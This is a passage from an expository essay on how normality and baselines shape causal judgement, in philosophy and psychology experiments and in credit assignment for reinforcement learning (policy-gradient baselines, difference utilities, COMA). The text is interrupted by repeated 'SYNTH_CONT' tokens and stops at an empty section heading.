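| Frequencies only | 1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3 | 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 |
| With the rule (0.1) | 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9 | 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 |

With frequencies alone, the professor is only a slightly stronger cause than the assistant, but adding the rule makes the difference large. The assistant still counts as a weak cause, unlike in the ordering.

The assistant's strength is 0.2 with or without the rule, but participants rated the assistant higher when professors were allowed to take pens. To reproduce that change, we would have to compare the two causes, for example by calculating each one's share of their total strength. The assistant's share is 0.2 / 1.1, or 18 per cent, with the rule and 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent, without it.

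The formula gives the same number as an expectation baseline. As we saw when discussing weights, an action with weight w has an effect of (1 − w) times the difference between its outcome and the average outcome of the alternatives. If the outcome is scored as 1 when it happens and 0 when it fails, the actual score is 1, and the difference is the probability that the outcome fails under the alternatives. Multiplying this by the probability that the event doesn't happen, 1 − w, gives Beckers and Vennekens's causal strength. With frequencies only, the professor's expectation baseline is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the effect is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

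They deal with the antidote before applying norms. When they work out what would have happened without the match, they let the lightning vary, because the match could have burned the forest through only events that actually occurred. They keep the coffee unpoisoned, because poisoning it would have been a new event. Without the antidote, the victim still drinks unpoisoned coffee and survives, so the antidote has a strength of zero.

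### Winning a car

Beckers and Vennekens's main example against the ordering is a contest with a ten-sided die. If the first throw is a 1, you win a car. If not, you get 100 more throws, and you win the car only if none of them is a 1. You throw a 1 straight away and win.

The first throw obviously caused the win. Without it, you would have won only by avoiding a 1 for 100 throws in a row, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But you can lose only if one of the later throws is a 1, and each 1 is atypical because it comes up only a tenth of the time. No losing world is therefore at least as normal as the actual world, so none counts as a witness, and the ordering implies that the first throw didn't cause you to win.

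Relaxing the rule about witnesses doesn't solve the problem by itself. The most probable way to lose is to miss on the first throw and then throw a 1 on the next, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If we judged the first throw by this witness alone, it would be a very minor cause. But you could also lose on the third throw, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or on the fourth, with a probability of about 0.073. Over all 100 later throws, these probabilities add up to almost exactly 0.9, which is the causal strength that Beckers and Vennekens give to the first throw.

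A defender of the ordering could describe the contest differently, replacing the 100 later throws with one variable for whether you get through all of them. Typically you don't, so the world in which you miss on the first throw and then fail is now more normal than what happened, and the first throw is a cause after all. But this means that the ordering can give different answers depending on how finely we divide the possibilities, as the mode does when we change the rounding. The sum of the probabilities is the same under both descriptions.

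In a variant of the contest, any first throw below 7 wins the car. Winning on the first throw has a probability of 0.6, so it is typical, and the ordering again implies that the throw wasn't a cause. Beckers and Vennekens give the throw a causal strength of about 0.4. They object that under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, no typical event can be a cause.

The ordering also has trouble with events that follow reliably from others. Beckers and Vennekens give an example in symbols, adapted here as a story. A power cut happens with probability 0.1. A generator starts whenever there is a cut and powers a lamp that otherwise runs on mains electricity. One evening the power fails, the generator starts and the lamp stays on, clearly because of the generator. But the witness is a world in which the power fails and the generator doesn't start, which violates one of the model's equations. Halpern and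 Hitchcock normally treat such violations as atypical, so the witness doesn't count.

Beckers and Vennekens intervene to stop the generator, which would certainly have left the lamp dark. The generator is off nine-tenths of the time, so its strength as a cause is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, where a dam holds during extraordinary rain and saves a town. They suggest that it wouldn't be atypical for a dam to break in such rain, so the world in which it breaks can be considered. That reasoning is plausible for the dam, but not for a generator that has never failed to start.

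### What an ordering can do without numbers

The story about the pens establishes only that both groups typically take them, so Beckers and Vennekens chose two probabilities above one half, 0.7 and 0.8. If assistants took pens 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, the assistant's strength would double to 0.4 and, without the rule, exceed the professor's 0.3. The number for the rule is even harder to justify, since nobody writes a department policy as a probability. An ordering needs only the judgement that a professor who leaves the pens alone is behaving more normally than one who takes them, which people can make without numbers.

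Probabilities also make any two worlds comparable, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Someone may have no opinion about whether it is more normal to find unneeded antidote in coffee or to find poison there, especially when one is unusual and the other is also wrong. A partial ordering lets that person leave the two worlds unranked, while assigning probabilities requires taking a position. This is less of a problem for Beckers and Vennekens because they don't have to compare each witness with the actual world, but they still need the probabilities.

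An ordering isn't necessarily simple, though. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) imagine a doctor who considers five yes-or-no variables that might be involved in a patient's headaches. These give 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds, which can be ranked in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, even without ties. Nobody could learn such a ranking as a list. Halpern and Hitchcock show that we can usually build the ranking from a few facts about what is typical for each variable, given the variables that directly influence it. They borrow this technique from Bayesian networks, which statisticians use to store probabilities, so it can simplify either approach.

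Much of the technical work uses neither the most normal world nor a probability-weighted sum. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) develops algorithms that look for causes under the plain Halpern-Pearl definition, which it treats as a widely accepted starting point. It lists the absence of normality among the definition's known limitations and lets users substitute a test that includes normality.

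### Whether normality makes causation subjective

Halpern and Hitchcock consider several worries about making causation depend on normality, besides the earlier objection that people with different norms would disagree about causes. Causation would be socially constructed, because laws and policies are social inventions; value-laden, because moral norms express values; context-dependent, because the relevant norm can change with the context; and vague, because normality comes in degrees.

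Halpern and Hitchcock again answer that only the equations need to be objective, and anyone can in principle test those by intervening. Philosophers such as David Lewis already accept that people's interests determine which of many causes they call "the" cause. Halpern and Hitchcock let the same interests help determine what counts as a cause at all, so the dispute is partly about which of these judgements should be called "actual causation". *Cause and Norm* adds that being selective is useful in practice, because abnormal events are usually the best ones to change. For example, making professors follow the rule is a better way to prevent a shortage of pens than letting them break it and stopping the assistants from taking any.

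The ordering can also show what people disagree about. Suppose a homeowner goes away during a hot spell, a neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. They would have survived if the weather had been cooler or if the neighbour had watered them. Philosophers variously hold that failing to act is never a cause, always a cause, a lesser kind of cause, or a cause only if the person should have acted. All of them can accept the same equations but differ over how normal it would have been for the neighbour to water the flowers, or how much this matters. If the neighbour had promised to water them, the world with watered flowers is more normal than the actual one, and the failure is a cause.

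Halpern and Hitchcock don't think anyone can choose a normality ordering at will. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused an injury has to defend the assumptions about what was normal, and the other side can attack them. We must also be able to apply the norm before we know what caused the outcome. This allows a rule against taking pens but excludes a rule against causing problems, because we would have to know who caused the problem to tell who broke the rule.

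Keeping norms separate from frequencies makes such arguments easier to follow. Someone who thinks the department's rule is unfair can remove it from Beckers and Vennekens's model and see the professor's causal strength fall from 0.9 to 0.3. With a single ordering, they would have to work out which parts of the ranking came from the rule and which from what professors usually do.

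## Which baseline people use in causal judgements

Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering and Beckers and Vennekens's sum of probabilities are both meant to match how people talk about causes, so experiments can help choose between them. The oldest evidence seems to favour using the single most normal alternative as the baseline. In Kahneman and Tversky's study of Mr Jones's fatal drive home, participants tended to complete a sentence beginning "if only" by replacing whatever had been unusual that day with his regular habit.

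In 1986, Kahneman and Dale Miller developed such findings into norm theory. They proposed that an event brings alternatives to mind after it happens, some from memories of similar occasions and some from imagination. In their theory, people compare the event with these alternatives rather than with an expectation fixed in advance, and the event seems abnormal if alternatives that differ from it come to mind easily.

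Replacing the unusual event with the usual one is consistent with using a modal baseline but doesn't establish it, because someone who completes a single sentence can report only one alternative. Most participants would mention the regular route whether everyone always picked the most normal alternative or that route was just more likely to come to mind than any other. Telling these possibilities apart requires judgements that could vary with how normal each alternative is.

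### Sampling the alternatives

An event could usually have gone differently in far more ways than anyone could check. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, suggest that people deal with this by sampling a few alternatives at random, with more normal ones more likely to come up. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, use this idea to measure how strongly a factor caused an outcome.

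Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and both were present. Let p be the normality of the factor we are judging and q the normality of the other one, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If only frequency matters, p and q are ordinary probabilities. A person judging the match imagines it being lit in a share p of cases and unlit in the rest, and runs a different check in each kind of case:

- If the match is unlit, was it necessary? The person keeps the oxygen as it was and asks whether the fire would have failed to start. It would have, so the score is 1.
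- If the match is lit, is it sufficient? The person now lets the oxygen vary and asks whether there would still be a fire. There would be one only if oxygen is present, so the average score is q.

The causal strength is the average over both kinds of case:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × q = (1 − p) + pq

If lit matches are rare (p = 0.1) and oxygen is common (q = 0.9), the match has a strength of 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. Swapping p and q gives the oxygen a strength of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. This fits people's tendency to name the match as the cause and leave out the oxygen.

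The formula also implies that a cause gets weaker when the other factor is unusual. Icard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number. The coin lands heads, the dice total 12, and Alex wins. If Alex needed a total above 2, which has a probability of 35/36, the coin's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 35/36 ≈ 0.99. If Alex needed a total above 11, which has a probability of 1/36, the coin's strength is about 0.51. Participants agreed less that Alex won because of the coin when the total had to be above 11.

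The first term, 1 − p, is the effect of the match against an expectation baseline if we hold the oxygen fixed. The term pq comes from checking whether the match would be enough under other conditions, which subtracting a baseline doesn't do.

### When either factor is enough

The second check makes the biggest difference when either factor could produce the outcome alone. Suppose lightning and a match both occur, and either would have started the fire. Removing the match changes nothing, so the check for necessity scores 0. Lighting it always produces a fire, so the check for sufficiency scores 1:

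(1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

The pattern is now reversed. A rare cause with p = 0.1 has a strength of 0.1, a common one with p = 0.9 has a strength of 0.9, and the normality of the other factor doesn't matter. If we instead subtract a baseline while holding the other factor fixed, both causes have an effect of zero, whether the baseline is the mode or the average.

As far as Icard and colleagues knew, nobody had predicted that people would see an abnormal event as less of a cause in these cases, so they ran two experiments to test this. In one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy enter a room. Suzy is supposed to be there in every version, but Billy is supposed to be there in only half. The detector needs two people in some versions and just one in others. Each participant read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector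 to go off. The first experiment used four stories about breaking rules, and the second used four about unlikely events. After exclusions for misremembering the story, 426 participants remained in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

| Event that participants rated | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Follows the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
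| Unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The averages moved in the predicted direction in all four comparisons. This supports the formula, but not necessarily the sampling explanation behind it. Icard and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether people imagine alternatives at random, and that the formula would work equally well if p and q measured normality in some other way.

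### A correlation across imagined worlds

The psychologist Tadeg Quillien proposed a different measure of causal strength. We imagine many worlds in which each factor occurs as often as it normally does. The strength of a cause is its correlation with the outcome across those worlds. The correlation is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated.

When both factors are necessary, the correlation is √(q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)), which gives 0.94 for the rare match and 0.10 for the common oxygen. When either factor is enough, it is √(p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)), which gives 0.10 for the rare cause and 0.94 for the common one. The sampling and correlation models therefore predict the same preferred cause in each of these cases.

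Quillien and Christopher Lucas found a case where the models can make different predictions. In *Plural Causes* (2026), Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas repeated the test with 356 participants. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins by getting at least two coloured balls. The chance of a coloured ball is 5 per cent in the first urn, 50 per cent in the second and 95 per cent in the third. The player draws three coloured balls and wins, and participants rate to what extent the player won because of each draw.

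In most rounds of this game, the ball from the first urn is white and the ball from the third is coloured, so the result depends on the second urn, which therefore has a very high correlation with winning. In the sampling formula, each draw's strength is p times the chance of winning with a coloured ball from that urn, because no single draw was necessary when the other two would have been enough. The table shows both calculations in their simplest form.

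| Chance of a coloured ball | Correlation with winning | Sampling formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Participants rated the middle urn highest, and their ratings of the other two didn't differ significantly. Quillien and Lucas had found the same pattern. This favours the correlation over the simple sampling formula, which predicts a slightly higher rating for the third urn than for the second, and a much lower one for the first.

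The versions that researchers fit to data add a parameter s, called the stability, which is the probability that an imagined world keeps a factor as it really was instead of drawing it afresh. Konuk and colleagues gave each model the value of s that fitted best. They also asked people about pairs of draws, such as whether the player won because of the balls from the second and third urns. The correlation model fitted better across all the questions about single draws and pairs, but the sampling model fitted better on the pairs alone.

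### Looking for a jump at one half

Both of these models weight all the alternatives by how normal they are, so an event's causal strength should change gradually with its probability. If people use a modal baseline instead, causal strength should drop suddenly at a probability of one half.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, showed 999 participants a game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if the first is green and the second is blue. Joe draws green and blue, and wins. Pictures of the boxes showed how likely he was to draw green from the first and blue from the second. Each probability varied from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, which gave 100 combinations. Each participant saw up to five combinations and rated how far they agreed that drawing green caused Joe to win.

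Halpern and Hitchcock don't say how people should rank the possible worlds in this game, so Morris and colleagues assumed that a more probable world is more normal. If the probability of green is above one half, a world where green isn't drawn is less normal than what happened, so drawing green isn't a cause. The ratings should therefore drop to the bottom of the scale as soon as the probability exceeds one half, and stay there.

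People rated green as less of a cause when it was more likely, but their ratings did not drop sharply in the middle of the range. Between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the decline was only about a third as steep as it was overall. The largest drop came when green was certain. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the trend in the other conditions implied a rating of 0.41 to 0.44 at that point, but the actual average was 0.27. Someone could defend the ordering by moving the threshold close to certainty, but then a world without green would have to count as at least as normal as the actual one even when nine in ten balls were green.

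The experiment also tested an expectation baseline, although Morris and colleagues don't call it that. One of the older measures they compared subtracts the average chance of winning from the chance of winning after drawing green. This gives q − pq, which has the same form as the advantage function. The measure's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.73, the same as the sampling formula's and significantly higher than the ordering's.

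A second experiment, with 1,013 participants, distinguished between these two formulas. Joe again drew both green and blue, but now either one was enough to win. Drawing green guarantees a win, so subtracting the average chance of winning from 1 gives 1 − (p + q − pq) = (1 − p)(1 − q), which falls as green becomes more common, but the ratings rose. The sampling formula, which reduces to p here, predicts a rise, and it had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.64. An expectation baseline on its own therefore describes people's judgements when both factors are needed, but predicts the wrong direction when either is enough.

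The sampling formula missed some patterns too. In the second experiment, people rated green slightly lower when blue was more common, but the formula for that case doesn't contain q. Most of this difference came from the condition in which blue was certain. In both experiments, the probability of green also stopped affecting ratings when blue was certain, except that ratings dropped in the first experiment when green became certain as well.

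The correlation formula explains some of this. When both balls are needed and blue is certain, winning depends entirely on green, so the correlation is 1 however common green is, as long as it isn't certain. The correlation also falls steeply as green approaches certainty. If q is 0.5, it drops from 0.41 to 0.30 as p goes from 0.8 to 0.9, and then to 0 as p reaches 1. The formula does less well when either ball is enough. Green's correlation with winning then falls to zero as blue approaches certainty, but the average rating with blue certain was still 0.64, only slightly below the 0.67 to 0.70 that the trend implied.

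These averages also may not reflect how each person judges. In the first experiment, about 70 per cent of the average ratings were between 4 and 6 on the original nine-point scale, but only 20 per cent of the individual ratings were. A smooth average could come from people who each give all-or-nothing answers but switch at different probabilities. But if most of them switched near one half, the average would have changed fastest there. The results therefore count against a shared threshold at one half, though they can't show whether each person's judgement changes gradually.

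### When something could have been done in several ways

Joe's draw has only two possibilities, green or not green. Most actions have more, so the mode and the average can differ in another way. Konuk and colleagues describe someone who eats cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie and gets a stomach ache. Any two of the three would have been enough to cause it. Was eating both the cake and the pie necessary for the stomach ache?

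This person eats cake 80 per cent of the time and pie 10 per cent of the time. There are three ways of not eating both:

- Cake without pie, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Together with the cheese, this still causes a stomach ache.
- Pie without cake, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. This also causes one.
- Neither, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This avoids it.

The most likely alternative is cake without pie, so under a modal baseline, eating both made no difference to the stomach ache. The sampling model weights all three alternatives by probability, which gives a 0.18 / 0.92 ≈ 0.20 chance of avoiding it.

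Omissions raise the same question, because someone could have done the missing action in many ways. In Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues' *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, people judge a collision by comparing it with what would have happened in other relevant situations. Tobias Gerstenberg and Simon Stephan extended this model to events that didn't happen. Suppose a ball rolls through a gate while a second ball sits still. Did the first ball go through because the second one didn't hit it? The second ball could have moved at many speeds and angles, and only some of them would have kept the first ball out.

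Gerstenberg and Stephan propose that when a second ball fails to hit the first, people imagine the collision that didn't happen. The more certain they are that it would have changed the result, the more they judge the omission to be a cause. If 70 per cent of the imagined collisions would have kept the first ball out, the omission has a strength of 0.7 when we weight them all and 1 when we use only the most common result. If 40 per cent would have kept it out, the strengths are 0.4 and 0. In their experiments, judgements depended on both the layout of the scene and what participants expected the second ball to do.

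This fits weighting better than an all-or-nothing comparison. However, someone could picture only the most normal path for the second ball, rather than many possible collisions, and still be unsure where the first ball would have bounced. They would then be using a single most normal action and a weighted range of outcomes.

### Between the average and the ideal

The formulas require a value for how normal each event is, and frequency alone doesn't determine that value. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people for the average, ideal and normal amounts of various things, such as hours of television watched in a day. The amount people called normal tended to lie between the other two. For example, someone who thinks people watch four hours on average but ideally would watch two might say that three hours is normal.

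In this example, three hours is below the mean and may not be a common amount. If people use it as their baseline, watching four hours counts as an hour too many, even though four is the average. Neither statistical baseline would give this result unless the weights also reflected what people consider good.

Icard and Knobe explain why such alternatives might come to mind. If we watch someone struggling with a puzzle, we think of the moves that would solve it, however unlikely that person is to make them. If the police routinely deny suspects their rights, we can still easily imagine them respecting those rights, because that is what they ought to do. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. They suggest this habit mainly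 serves decision-making, where it helps to think first of options worth choosing.

The relative weight of frequency and acceptability is less clear. Icard and colleagues describe a version of the pen story in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. When an assistant and a professor each take a pen, a frequency-based measure should pick out the assistant, whose behaviour is unusual. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, so the rule outweighed frequency in that story. Nobody has a general formula for combining the two. Icard and colleagues assume only that an event comes to mind more readily if it is more frequent or more acceptable.

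### What participants mean by "caused"

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann object that moral norms may change how people understand the question. "The professor caused the problem" can mean that the shortage depended on what the professor did, or that the professor should answer for it. Participants who take it the second way could agree more strongly with the statement about the professor even if they imagine the same alternatives for both people. Their ratings would then reflect whom they hold accountable rather than which baseline they use.

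The reversal that Icard and colleagues found is hard to explain in this way. If "caused" meant "was accountable for", breaking a rule should raise Billy's rating whether the detector needs one person or two, but it lowered his rating when one person was enough. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still play some part. In the only story with a good outcome, where both people's actions were needed to start a car, breaking a rule raised the rating by less than in the other stories, perhaps because participants didn't want to credit a wrongdoer.

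In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues tested whether norms affect causal judgements when there is no person to blame. They showed 275 participants videos of two balls colliding near a paddle and a tube, and stopped each video before one of the balls reached a goal. They had told participants either that the balls weren't supposed to collide or that the paddle wasn't supposed to do what it did. When asked what would cause the ball to reach the goal, participants chose a factor more often if it had broken the rule. A later experiment varied whether the objects seemed to be agents, and the effect was about the same size.

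The normality of one event can also change how people judge two others. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), O'Neill, Henne and colleagues told 626 people a story in which Mike accidentally knocks a bottle in a bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter deliberately pushes him, and the bottle falls and spills. Jack is either a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach, or slow and badly placed. Participants rated Mike or Peter as the cause of the spill on a scale from 0 to 1.

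| Jack's attempt | Mike's knock | Peter's push |
|---|---|---|
| Easy catch | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Difficult catch | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Peter does the same thing in both versions, and Jack never touches the bottle. The difference makes sense if people imagine what would have happened without the push, since the push makes more difference if Jack would probably have caught the bottle. But the story changes Jack's skill as well as how normal his attempt is, so it doesn't isolate normality. One story in the second experiment has a cleaner contrast. In it, a barista secretly serves decaffeinated coffee to someone who drinks coffee either every day or almost never.

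Other results suggest that people do think about responsibility. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2018), participants read a story in which Tom and Ben park in two central spaces on a Friday, and a delivery truck that needs one of the spaces can't unload. Tom had parked there every day that week. Ben either had too or was parking there for the first time. When a sign had told the two men about the truck, participants rated Ben's unusual parking 6.07 out of 10 on average and Tom's habitual parking 4.86. When neither man could have known about the truck, the two ratings didn't differ significantly.

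The sampling formula does not include what Tom and Ben knew. Ben's parking was equally rare, and equally necessary for the problem, in both versions. A defender of the formula could say that knowledge affects which alternatives come to mind, because we more readily imagine a driver parking elsewhere if he has read a sign. This is possible, but the theory is then harder to test unless someone measures those alternatives separately. In Kirfel and Lagnado's second experiment, the truck arrived unpredictably, and how often each man parked there no longer had a detectable effect on the ratings.

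The two sides may also be wrong to look for a single meaning of "cause". Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection*, argues that picking out one cause among many is only one kind of causal judgement, and that no single concept of causation underlies every kind. On this view, rules can influence whether we name the professor or the assistant as the cause without affecting whether the shortage depended on both of them.

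### Comparing the models since 2025

O'Neill and colleagues also compared the sampling and correlation models. Across the five stories in their second experiment, which had about 2,100 participants, the correlation model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 and the sampling model's at 0.84. But O'Neill and colleagues had to infer how normal each event seemed from the same ratings the models were meant to explain, which made it much easier for both models to fit the ratings. They call the differences between the models small.

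Both models sometimes predict people's judgements poorly. In a second experiment by Konuk and colleagues, a player won by drawing two purple balls or two orange ones, and participants also explained losses. Under these rules, the player loses whenever neither pair is complete. Both models predicted the ratings for losses poorly with this definition, but a version that defined a loss as drawing no coloured balls fitted very well. Participants knew the rules, so the poor fit seems to come from how people represent the outcome, which a theory of the baseline alone can't explain.

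In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues looked at how much individuals differ. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice influence one another and asked each student for 56 judgements, some about what would have happened to a particular mouse and some about what caused its hormone levels. The two best models fitted about equally well. Both assume that people imagine worlds partway between what actually happened to the mouse and what is usual for mice.

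Students varied widely in how closely they stayed with the actual mouse. For about a fifth of them, the best model ignored it and used only the usual probabilities. The two leading models' predictions about causes correlated with the students' average judgements at about 0.95, but when Rehder and colleagues calculated the correlation for each student separately, the average was 0.73. All the models in the study measure causes by correlation, so the results don't show whether correlation is the right measure.

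None of these recent comparisons includes a modal baseline. They compare different ways of weighting alternatives, so the evidence against the mode still comes mainly from the averages in Morris and colleagues' experiments. The recent comparisons also don't show whether people imagine alternatives one at a time. If each person imagines a single random alternative and gives an all-or-nothing answer, the average across many people is still smooth.

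A better test would ask the same person about many probabilities, with several questions between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone with a modal baseline should switch answers at about the same probability each time. Someone who imagines one alternative at random should answer the same question inconsistently, naming green as a cause only some of the time. Someone who weights many alternatives should give intermediate ratings that barely change as the probability crosses one half.

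## Baselines for assigning credit when AI systems are trained

People who train AI systems also have to decide which choices led to a result. A chess program may make forty moves before it wins, and a language model may write a thousand words before it receives a single reward. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and they usually address it by subtracting a baseline from the reward.

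Many training programs then use a policy-gradient update. A policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. After each sampled action, the program changes the parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here R is the reward that followed, b is the baseline, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action. The gradient, ∇ log π(a), is the direction that raises this probability fastest. R − b is the action's credit. Positive credit makes the action more likely, and negative credit makes it less likely. If b is the agent's average return, the credit estimates the advantage. The simplest version, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm from 1992, has no baseline, so b = 0.

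### Why the baseline cancels

A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled action has no influence on the average update. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove this for teams of agents, and the proof for a single agent takes one line. To find the baseline's average contribution, we weight each action by its probability and add up:

Σ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇(Σ π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0

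The first step uses ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a). The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

We can take b outside the sum only if it is the same for every action the policy might have sampled, though it can still depend on the situation. *Le Critique* (2026) gives a more general condition for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The baseline can use any extra information that is statistically independent of the next token, given the text so far. For example, it could use an answer key, since the key doesn't depend on what the model writes.

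Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.25, and a single parameter, the log-odds of a right answer, controls this probability. A right answer has a reward of 1 and a gradient of 0.75, while a wrong one has a reward of 0 and a gradient of −0.25. The table shows how much one answer changes the parameter with each baseline.

| Baseline | Push after a right answer | Push after a wrong answer | Average push | Variance of the push |
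|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mode) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 (average) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.012 |

The average update is the same in every row, but the model learns only from right answers in the first row and only from wrong answers in the last. The variance of the updates also differs, which matters because each update uses a small number of answers. Using the mode as the baseline gives the noisiest updates here, and the average isn't the best baseline either.

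*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the baseline that gives the least noise, an average of the rewards that weights each answer by its probability times the squared length of its gradient. In the example, a right answer moves the parameter three times as far as a wrong one, which raises the best baseline from 0.25 to 0.75. Li and colleagues consider this baseline impractical for large models because calculating the weights requires extra gradients. *On-policy RL With Optimal Reward Baseline* later reported stable training and more varied answers from language models trained with a baseline designed to minimise this noise.

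### When the baseline is part of the goal

The baseline no longer cancels if the effect is the goal or reward, as in CEHRL. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it has an effect on the box. With the mode as the baseline, only pushing the box earns a point, so the agent learns to push it. With the average as the baseline, all three actions have an effect and earn a point, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

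Even just subtracting a baseline from the reward can change what an agent learns over several steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In the first, every action earns 10 points. In the second, one action earns 1 point and the other earns none. An agent trained on points should choose the first room. But if we reward it only for the difference between its points and the equally weighted average over the actions in its room, it earns 0 in the first room and can earn 0.5 in the second. It therefore learns to choose the second room, where it earns 1 point instead of 10.

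A policy-gradient baseline doesn't cause this mistake, because the update for choosing a room still uses the full reward that follows, either 10 points or 1 point, and subtracts the same baseline for both rooms.

### Teams of agents

When several agents share a reward, each agent's credit can depend heavily on luck and on what the others did. Suppose a delivery driver can go north and deliver 9 parcels, go south and deliver 6, or stay at the depot and deliver none. The other drivers together deliver 40 parcels on a bad day and 70 on a good one. If the driver goes north on a bad day and south on a good one, the team's totals are 49 and 76, which makes the southern route look better.

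David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed two ways to remove the other drivers' parcels from the comparison. The Wonderful Life Utility takes the team's actual reward and subtracts the reward the team would have received if the agent had taken a fixed default action. The Aristocrat Utility instead subtracts the average team reward over the agent's possible actions. Both keep the other agents' actions as they were.

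| Driver's action | Wonderful Life Utility (default: stay) | Aristocrat Utility (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Go north | 9 | 4 |
| Go south | 6 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | −5 |

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* sets the default to zero and compares the result to the change in the team's reward if the agent "had never existed", hence the reference to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* argues that the subtraction removes much of the noise caused by other agents' activity.

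According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, both utilities are "factored", meaning that any change of action that raises an agent's own utility also raises the team's reward if the other agents' actions stay the same. This holds whenever the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so the Wonderful Life Utility is factored whatever default we choose.

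The default can still affect how easily an agent learns. The Aristocrat Utility gives a clearer signal, but calculating it requires averaging over the agent's actions. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* presents the Wonderful Life Utility as the alternative that avoids this calculation.

Foerster and colleagues chose the average for their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). The credit for agent i is:

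Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) × Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ)), summed over u′ᵢ

Here s is the situation, u lists all the agents' actions, u₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action, and u′ᵢ is an action that agent i could have taken. Q is the team's expected return, which a neural network called a critic estimates using information about the whole team that is available only during training.

Foerster and colleagues give several reasons against using a default action. Someone has to choose the default, and it is often unclear which action it should be. Calculating what would have happened under the default action usually requires a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent. A network could estimate the default's reward instead, but this would add another source of error.

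The Aristocrat Utility had a circularity problem in earlier work, which trained agents to estimate the value of their actions. The agent's policy determined the weights in the average over actions, and that average helped determine the policy. This circularity is harmless in a policy-gradient method because the baseline does not change the expected update.

COMA also calculates the average with little computation. Its critic takes the other agents' actions as input and estimates the value of every action of one agent in a single pass. For five agents with ten actions each, the critic needs ten outputs instead of one for each of the 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations of actions.

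Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. They compared it with a version that uses V, the average return over the actions of the whole team, as the baseline it subtracts. In that version, one agent's good move can raise the credit of all its teammates. The table shows the average percentage of battles won by each version and by a simple hand-written strategy.

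| Units on each side | COMA | V as baseline | Hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 63 |

COMA won more often than the version with V in all four battles, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in every battle except the one with wraiths. The version with V also had to learn Q and V separately, which may have added errors. The experiment is modest evidence for averaging over one agent's actions instead of the whole team's. It doesn't compare the average with a default action or the mode.

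Seven years later, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still explained COMA through Wolpert and Tumer's idea. By then, researchers training language models faced the same choice of baseline.

### Greedy answers and group averages

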